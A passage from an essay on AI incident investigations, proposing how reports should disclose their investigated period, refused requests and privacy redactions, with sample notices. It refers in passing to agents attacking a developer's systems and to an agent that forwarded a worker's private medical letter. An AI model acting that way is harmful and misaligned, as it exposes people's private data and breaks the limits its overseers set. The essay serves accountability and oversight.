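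A notice for an AI investigation could follow the same principle. For the Hugging Face report, it might have read: "OpenAI chose the period we investigated, June 26 to July 13. We did not investigate the message boards that agents used in training from May, or the attacks on OpenAI's systems after July 13. We could not run the main model. OpenAI redacted some details of its training, which we do not consider important to our conclusions." The notice should also list each request that the company refused or only partly met, and the company's reason. SB 53 requires California developers to describe redactions in the safety documents they publish, but a description of deleted text would not cover questions that nobody investigated.

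### If the redactions protected users

Most of the redactions in these reports protect a company's methods. The investigators came closest to protecting outsiders when they left out some search terms because the terms named other companies' services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. The transcripts came from tests, so OpenAI could supply them unredacted without exposing its customers' ordinary chats. An investigation of the agent that forwarded the clinic letter would need different arrangements.

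A company negotiating the wording of a notice can protect its own trade secrets or choose to disclose them. The worker whose letter the agent forwarded would have no part in that negotiation, and the company could not waive the worker's privacy. Someone independent of both the developer and the investigators should therefore check the wording. METR weighed Anthropic's interests against the public's, and that test would need to consider the user's interests separately.

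A limit of 30 quotations would make little sense as a privacy rule, because even one quotation can identify a person and the limit could exclude many harmless ones, though it may restrict how much competitors can learn from a model's reasoning. Paraphrasing would not be enough either. "The agent read that the worker was starting treatment for addiction" reveals the secret in different words, so the investigators would have to write only that the agent had opened a medical letter.

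The developer would probably have to mask the transcripts before the investigators saw them, so it could no longer attest that they were unredacted. It could instead attest to the masking rules it used, the number of sessions it masked or withheld, and having hidden nothing else. An independent reader could compare a sample with the originals.

METR's test of importance would still be useful, with one change. Removing a name or a diagnosis will seldom affect a conclusion about an agent's behaviour, so if a developer claims user privacy for a redaction that does, the investigators should explain why a general description would not have protected the user equally well. They should also publish the number of privacy redactions, even if none is important, because a sudden increase could mean that the developer is using privacy to hide its own mistakes.

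A developer could not cite user privacy to justify withdrawing from an investigation without saying so publicly, because the investigators could protect users by omitting their details. A published report on the clinic incident might carry this notice: "We read 40 masked sessions from March 2 to 31. The developer chose these dates and refused our request for April. It masked names and medical details before we saw the sessions, and an independent reader compared ten of them with the originals. We have left out the worker's job and the size of the company to make the worker harder to identify." The developer could not cite user privacy to delete the sentence about April, since it contains nothing about a user.
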